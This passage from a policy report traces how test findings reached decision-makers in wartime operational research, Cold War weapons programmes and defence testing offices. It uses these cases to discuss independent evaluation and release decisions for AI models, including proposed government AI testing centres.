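Rotation was less systematic. Some section heads thought scientists went stale if they stayed too long, and the pioneers from Fighter Command moved constantly between theatres of war. But Dickins stayed at Bomber Command throughout Arthur Harris's command, and the work of several other long-serving analysts improved. The RAF had a central office that circulated reports, but it never had a satisfactory system for coordinating the sections. The US Navy's anti-submarine group came closer, because its analysts returned from postings at bases to a central staff in Washington. The group also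 served the army's aircraft, so a lesson from one service could reach the other without a formal exchange.

Other American groups learned directly from the British. Bomber Command's section trained the analysts of the US Eighth Air Force, who worked alongside its officers, as The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force* describes. The Americans also recruited lawyers because they thought someone used to questioning expert witnesses could master a new problem quickly.

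### The depth-charge setting

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes under water. In the first two years of the war, aircraft attacking German submarines, or U-boats, usually dropped charges set to explode at 100 to 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners expected a U-boat's crew to see the aircraft coming and dive, so they set the charge for the depth they estimated the boat could reach before the charge went off.

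E. J. Williams, a physicist in Coastal Command's section, analysed the attacks up to August 1941. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably done so, and 15 per cent had caused some damage. He then sorted the attacks by how long the U-boat had been out of sight. In about 40 per cent of them, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds.

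This changed the choice of target. A U-boat that dived early might have turned in any direction, so the aircraft's crew no longer knew where to aim, and a charge set to the right depth would probably miss to one side. The crew knew where a surfaced U-boat was, but a charge set for 100 feet exploded far beneath it. The charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so at that setting it could not sink a U-boat shallower than about 80 feet. Set for 25 feet, with a lethal radius of 20 feet, it would cover depths from 5 to 45 feet.

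Williams estimated that a U-boat in sight or only just submerged was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. If that ratio applies to each attack, the 40 per cent of attacks made on visible or barely submerged boats accounted for 87 per cent of the total opportunity (400 units out of 460), and the old setting was designed for the attacks that made up the other 13 per cent.

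Williams recommended concentrating on boats at or near the surface. But a paper of December 1939 had already argued that attacks on boats that had been submerged for a long time would achieve little, and Coastal Command's staff knew that surfaced boats mattered most. Williams added figures that made the old depth-charge setting hard to defend.

The staff accepted the argument, but the equipment was not ready. The Air Ministry says that charges at the time could not explode at less than 100 feet, and that a detonator that worked at 25 feet appeared only in July 1942. That was about 11 months after the last attacks in Williams's data and 31 months after the earlier paper. Coastal Command later issued a tactical instruction with standing orders for crews to use the shallowest setting, which was 25 feet for the 250-pound charge.

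A stronger explosive was also slow to arrive. The analysts pressed for one in 1941, because the chance of a kill grows roughly with the cube of the lethal radius. A 20 per cent larger radius gives about 73 per cent more kills (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). But the Admiralty, which allocated explosives for the war at sea, gave priority to torpedoes and the navy's own anti-submarine weapons. Charges filled with the powerful explosive Torpex became available in April 1942.

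### How much the new setting achieved

The share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank the boat rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. The depth setting accounts for an unknown part of this rise, because Torpex arrived three months before the new detonator, and crews also got better training, bombsights and instructions on how far apart to drop their charges.

In HistoryNet's simpler American version, scientists recommended changing the depth-charge setting from 75 feet to 25, and attacks instantly became five times as lethal. American forces may have had different equipment, but the British improvement was not instant. The historian Baxter gives the Torpex charge a leading part but warns that no single weapon, technology or tactic decided the campaign. He also notes that only one U-boat kill is attributed to Coastal Command before 1942. Any multiplier based on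 a single kill is unreliable, because chance could produce a count of one even if the expected number were anywhere from almost zero to five or six.

The physical argument for the shallower setting doesn't depend on these statistics, because a charge that explodes 80 feet too deep can't sink a surfaced boat. Coastal Command was therefore right to change the setting without waiting for a precise estimate of the benefit.

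### When advice met a rival command

Blackett believed that analysts usually found the most important problems themselves, but officers did not always welcome this. He and Williams recommended diverting bombers from the bombing of Germany to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. Air Marshal John Slessor later complained that scientists "must stick to their lasts", as quoted in the Naval Submarine League's review of a book by the historian Stephen Budiansky. Slessor also called operational research absolutely essential to a modern air force, but he objected to what he called "strategy by slide rule".

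Slessor had a point, because the analysts could estimate how many U-boats an extra patrol would find but could not weigh a ship saved against a factory bombed. The dispute also took longer to settle than a change in tactics, since Coastal Command could tell its own crews how to attack but could not take another command's bombers or the Admiralty's explosives.

### What AI companies and governments lack

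Coastal Command's analysts and commanders both wanted to lose fewer ships. AI companies and governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. Competing companies are more like Bomber Command and Coastal Command arguing over aircraft, except that both commands answered to a war cabinet.

Blackett's team was cleared to see everything in the operations room. AI companies and governments keep secrets from each other, which is why Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted the order against Claude Fable 5. METR's team at Anthropic has something like the access Blackett's analysts had, but it does not work on a government's behalf.

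At Coastal Command, one person could change a tactic, and the head of the analysts could walk into his office. An AI company could copy this fairly easily by giving evaluators direct access to the executive who approves releases. It is much harder to copy across the industry, because each company has to decide how to respond to a warning about a technique that works on every company's models, and the government may want a say as well.

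The fourth condition, **rapid feedback**, is met for some AI risks. Testers can try a jailbreak hundreds of times in a day, which gives them far more data than Williams had. This feedback helps more with repairs than with judging danger, because nobody can learn the rate of catastrophes this way. Even after 20 releases without a catastrophe, the true risk could be almost 14 per cent per release, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

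Under Larnder's rules, analysts could criticise their command bluntly in private, but a report for outsiders normally needed a covering letter from the command's staff. If a study identified the best way to use some equipment and also showed that the command had been using it badly, Larnder wanted the version for outsiders rewritten so that readers could not infer the misuse. This helped commanders trust their analysts. An AI evaluator under the same rules might get a fast hearing from managers but leave the government and the public uninformed. Post-war defence organisations, such as the Pentagon's test office, had to deal with this conflict between access and independence in peacetime.

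Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for applying these wartime designs to AI evaluation. The closest is probably *People, ideas, machines VII*, in which Cummings says he thinks the career of R. V. Jones, Britain's wartime head of scientific intelligence for the air staff, has lessons for governments and people running AI companies. Cortes recommends that governments build lasting relationships with experts in frontier technologies and let them work on strategy and operations as well as equipment. Neither discusses how a test result should reach the person deciding on a release.

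As at Biggin Hill, governments and developers could rehearse their response, which would need no new law and no shared secrets. A tester would report a made-up jailbreak, and everyone from the company's engineers to the responsible cabinet secretary would handle it as if it were real while someone timed each step. A rehearsal before the launch of Fable 5 might have shown that officials had no routine for sending a developer the evidence, but it would not have made the two sides agree on how dangerous the real jailbreak was.

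### The dated chain

| Case | Who found what | Who was told | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Watson-Watt and Wilkins, 26 February 1935: radio waves could reveal an aircraft | Tizard Committee and Dowding | Dowding released research money; Parliament funded five stations in December 1935 | Five stations in continuous use by September 1938, 20 by September 1939 |
| Interception method | RAF officers and scientists at Biggin Hill, 1936: controllers could guide fighters to most daylight raids | RAF commanders; exact date unclear | RAF; exact date unclear | Fighter Command adopted the method |
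| H2S | TRE scientists, 1 November 1941: airborne radar could pick out towns | Cherwell and RAF leaders; exact dates unclear | Air Ministry; exact date unclear | Several Pathfinder squadrons had it by the end of 1942 |
| Depth setting | Williams, from attacks up to August 1941: charges exploded too deep for the best targets | Coastal Command's staff; exact date unclear | Coastal Command; exact date unclear | Detonator for 25 feet available in July 1942 |
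| Stronger explosive | Coastal Command's analysts, 1941: a larger lethal radius would sink many more U-boats | Coastal Command | Admiralty, which controlled supplies | Torpex charges available in April 1942 |

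## Cold War designs: Skunk Works, the Aerospace Corporation and the Pentagon's test office

Unlike Coastal Command's analysts, the companies that sold aircraft, rockets and weapons to the US government during the Cold War had a reason to call a product ready before it was. Lockheed's Skunk Works did most of the early testing of its own aircraft, and a small government office worked with it every day. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit founded in 1960, checks companies' rockets for the government before launch. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post that Congress created in 1983, reports on whether a weapon works under realistic combat conditions before the Pentagon can decide on full production.

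### A spy plane in eight months

In May 1954 Lockheed offered the Air Force a light, high-flying spy plane, and the Air Force turned it down. Scientists advising President Eisenhower liked the design, but CIA director Allen Dulles was reluctant to take it on. Two of the advisers, Edwin Land and James Killian, went to the president in early November. Eisenhower gave final approval on 24 November and put the CIA in charge, partly to keep the project out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy.

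Two days later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *That New Black Magic*, Lockheed's chief engineer, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, told five engineers that they would start on Monday. The magazine dates the first flight of the aircraft, later named the U-2, to 4 August 1955, 248 days after work began, though another account puts it three days earlier. Officials had taken about six months to accept the design, not much less than Lockheed took to build the first aircraft.

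Johnson's engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line. When something proved hard to build, they gathered the mechanics around the drawing, pencilled in a change and usually solved the problem within hours.

Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, had his own contract, finance and security staff, so he seldom had to wait for other parts of the agency. In February 1955, before the formal contract was ready, he wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to Johnson's home, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The contract was for 20 aircraft at $22.5 million. The CIA specified the plane's performance and let Lockheed decide how to build it.

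### Kelly Johnson's rules

Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* sets out Johnson's way of working. The Skunk Works manager has almost complete control of the programme and reports to a division president or higher. The military and the company each keep a small but strong project office, and the two are in contact every day. They write few reports but record important work thoroughly. The project uses 10 to 25 per cent of the usual number of people.

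Small offices save time because fewer people have to agree. Daily contact saves time only if the people talking have the authority to decide. If a military officer had to ask headquarters about every change, engineers who talked to him every day would still wait a week for an answer.

Johnson also insisted that the company test its own aircraft in flight, at least in the early stages, because otherwise it would soon lose the ability to design new ones. AI developers have a similar reason to test their own models, but such tests give outsiders little protection against a company that judges its own results too leniently. In another rule, Johnson recommended that the agreed specification list the important military requirements the company knew it would not meet, with the reasons. An AI developer could help guard against lenient self-assessment by giving its government tester a similar list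 of known failures before each release.

The U-2 project avoided much of the work of an ordinary programme. The CIA paid from a secret reserve fund, so it did not have to defend the project in a public budget. The agency took engines from existing Air Force production because a separate order might have revealed the project. It also needed only a few aircraft, for specially trained pilots. To save weight, Johnson designed the plane for much gentler manoeuvres than a combat aircraft and attached the tail with three bolts. The plane was fragile and hard to fly, but the CIA could accept this because it chose the pilots. An AI company cannot choose its users so carefully once a model is on general sale.

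Secrecy also kept out people who might have questioned the project's assumptions. Land's committee had thought the plane had a good chance of avoiding detection, but radar tracked it on its first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956.

### The Aerospace Corporation's second opinion

In the 1950s the Air Force hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the technical work on its ballistic missiles. Its engineers saw other manufacturers' designs, and those manufacturers feared the company would use that knowledge to compete with them. After criticism in Congress, the Air Force had the non-profit Aerospace Corporation set up in 1960 to take over much of this work.

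The corporation runs a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). A federal agency sponsors such a centre and provides most of its money, while a university, non-profit or company operates it. The centre meets a long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Federal procurement rules give it unusual access to government and company data, including trade secrets, and attach conditions:

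- It must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and act objectively in the public interest.
- It must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency.
- It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.
- It may not bid against them for federal contracts, except for contracts to run an FFRDC.

A rocket company can therefore show Aerospace its data without helping a future rival. Aerospace's engineers start work long before the rocket reaches the pad. They review the design and the manufacturer's test results, examine the records of individual parts, and independently calculate the rocket's path and the forces on it. If their answers differ from the manufacturer's, the two sides look for the reason. Before the launch, Aerospace tells the military whether it judges the rocket ready, and the military decides whether to launch.

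Much of this work happens while the manufacturer is still building the rocket, so the second opinion doesn't have to add much time. Reviewing a rocket that is new to the military takes longer. The Air Force took from June 2013 to May 2015 to certify SpaceX's Falcon 9 to launch its satellites.

Independent review can still miss a simple mistake. On 30 April 1999 a Titan rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit because a number in its flight software had a misplaced decimal point. Aerospace and other organisations were monitoring the work. The contractor that independently checked the software had not tested the number used in the flight, much as AI testers may examine a different checkpoint from the one a company releases. Engineers at the launch site noticed odd readings about a week before the launch, but nobody resolved their question.

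Aerospace also depends on the government being the rocket company's customer. The government can therefore use the contract to require access to data, and it can refuse to launch its own satellite. AI testers lack this leverage, and a similar centre for AI would have it only over models that the government buys.

### Why Congress wanted a separate tester

The American armed services test the weapons they order. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) explains that programme managers care most about cost, schedule and performance targets, and may see cutting or delaying tests as a way to make up for overruns elsewhere. In the early 1980s critics in Congress suspected the services of running easy tests and presenting the results too favourably. Congress responded in 1983 by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who works in the defence secretary's office, outside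 the services' buying and testing organisations.

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director of the Pentagon's test office with the Senate's consent. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The director can take a concern straight to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval.

For a major weapon, the procedure in the U.S. Code works like this:

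1. The director approves the test plan and its planned funding in writing.
2. The service's testers have typical military users try the weapon in realistic conditions. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in work they would also do in combat. A computer simulation alone does not count as the test.
3. The director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
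4. The defence secretary and the defence committees in Congress receive the same report, word for word. The secretary may attach comments.
5. The department may then make its final decision on going beyond low-rate initial production, the limited production that comes before full-rate manufacture.

The Pentagon must wait for the test director's report before starting full production of a weapon, but it doesn't have to follow the report. The defence secretary can order production even if the director considers the weapon ineffective, though Congress will have the director's reasons. The director therefore has less power than the National Security Agency would have under Gottheimer and Lawler's AI bill, which would generally make the agency's recommendations binding.

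The rule has a gap because low-rate production can continue for years. The Patriot PAC-3 missile system failed to meet all its main requirements in its 2002 operational test. The Pentagon postponed the full-rate decision, but the programme kept buying missiles two years at a time, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units performed well against simple missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The full-rate decision on the Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

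Late testing is another problem because a military service may have spent heavily on production before it learns of a fault. GAO (1994) recommended ways to reduce the risk of committing to production too early and finding expensive faults afterwards. The U.S. Code requires tests of how well a weapon survives enemy fire to take place early enough for engineers to correct the design before full production.

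The director's legal independence did not prevent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from ordering in May 2025 that the office's staff be cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

### Does independent testing cause delay?

Programme offices have long complained that the director demands too much. In its 2014 study, the director's office looked at 115 programmes that had fallen behind schedule. Most were at least six months late, and most had more than one reason for the delay.

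| Reason for delay | Programmes affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Tests revealed a performance problem | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Problems in carrying out tests | 26 |

All 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out tests also had at least one other reason for delay. Sixteen of the 26 were in the Navy, where a common cause of the trouble was that ships, targets or the weapon itself were unavailable, a problem similar to waiting for access to an AI model. Of the 87 programmes with performance problems, 38 had them only in developmental tests, which engineers use to improve a design, 17 had them only in operational tests, and 32 had them in both.

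The office was defending its own work. It studied only delayed programmes, so its figures can't show whether programmes with more testing finish later. It also counted the reasons for delays rather than the days lost to each. If a test reveals a fault and the repair takes a year, the office attributes that year to the fault. This is fair if the fault would have mattered in combat, but a manager who thinks the director set a needlessly high standard would attribute the year to testing.

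GAO examined that complaint more independently. The director oversaw 454 programmes in the fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and the services named only 42 that had significant disputes with the office. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and concluded that the director's concerns were valid in all ten. Three had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Two of these, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of a destroyer, involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. Service officials still thought some of the tests went beyond what was necessary. GAO's count also leaves out managers who disagreed with the director but gave in quietly.

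An assessment the Pentagon commissioned in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or delay. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again*, by POGO, an advocacy group that supports the test office, cites a 1997 GAO study that found operational testing saves money and time in fielding weapons that work.

Independent testing seems to delay weapons mainly by revealing faults that need repair. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* reports that operational tests often revealed new problems, but sometimes revealed ones that programme staff already knew about and had not fixed. In those cases, fixing the known problems earlier would have saved more time than a faster test.

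### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has proposed new testing bodies for AI. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests that the Commerce Department sponsor an FFRDC, much as the military sponsors Aerospace's. The laboratory would develop better ways of evaluating models, look for security weaknesses such as jailbreaks, advise on export controls, and respond quickly to urgent developments. CAISI would help oversee it.

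The main argument for an FFRDC is that it can recruit outside federal hiring rules and pay scales. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum that most government employees can earn, and senior researchers at least five times that maximum. The Federation describes a small version with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

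Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department gave notice of its National Cybersecurity FFRDC on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to run it on 24 September 2014. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release seven more flagship models before a centre announced today could open.

The Federation argues that existing centres can't do the whole job because they serve other purposes. The Software Engineering Institute works for the Defense Department, and Commerce's cybersecurity centre does not evaluate models in general. But using an existing centre would save most of the 18 months for a narrower job, such as the review of the NSA's benchmarking that the Federation has separately proposed.

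The sponsor would matter in that case, because conflict-of-interest rules keep a centre from competing with the companies it examines but don't make it independent of the agency that funds it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a centre that depends on that department might hesitate to call the benchmark poor. The Energy Department would be a better sponsor.

The proposal would do less to speed up deployment decisions. It gives the laboratory no right to examine an unreleased model, and it does not require the developer to wait for the laboratory's report or respond to it. Better-paid experts could shorten testing and analysis, but they would still need the developer's permission to begin.

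### An enlarged CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes expanding CAISI into a centre called CAISI+. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of its work would depend on a secure computing cluster, because some tests require the model's weights and a hostile government might try to steal them. The cluster could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips.

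The director of CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could warn the national security adviser directly, contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior National Security Council officials. The Pentagon's test director has similar direct access to the defence secretary.

The centre could warn the president quickly, but nothing in the plan requires it to send the developer the prompts behind a warning. The Federation leaves compulsory access to models for a later study of the government's legal powers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the plan by the think tank IAPS, includes an exemption from freedom-of-information requests for companies' sensitive commercial data. This might make companies more willing to share data, but it would also make it harder for outsiders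 to learn how companies responded to a warning.

Even with the increase that NIST plans for fiscal 2027, CAISI would have less than half of the lowest annual budget proposed for CAISI+. The October plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to White House advisers would bring it closer to the president, but would not give it the legal standing or staff that the Federation wants. It is unclear whether Commerce has taken any formal step towards the laboratory. Because the testing framework is secret, it is also hard for outsiders to know whether an existing research centre is reviewing the NSA's benchmark.

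Neither of the two new institutions would require decisions to wait for a report, as the Pentagon's rule does. Congress could add such a requirement for models that reach a dangerous capability threshold. A developer could give such a model to trusted partners, but could not release it to the public until an independent tester's report had reached the company's board and a congressional committee. The company could still disagree with the report. The tester would need a deadline, which the Pentagon's rule does not set for its director, because a late report could otherwise block a release indefinitely. The law would also have to limit the number of trusted partners, or a company could keep adding them without making a formal public release, as the Army kept buying Patriots.

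### The dated chain

| Case | Who found what | Who was told | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | Scientific advisers, by October 1954: Lockheed's design could meet the need for spy flights | Eisenhower, early November 1954 | Eisenhower, 24 November 1954 | Work began on 29 November; first flight on 4 August 1955 |
| Titan launch | Launch-site engineers, about a week before 30 April 1999: odd readings | Colleagues at the manufacturer; exact date unclear | Air Force launched on 30 April | No correction before launch; satellite left in a useless orbit |
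| Patriot PAC-3 | Operational testers, 2002: system did not meet all its main requirements | Defence officials; exact date unclear | Pentagon postponed the full-rate decision; exact date unclear | Army modified the software and kept buying missiles |
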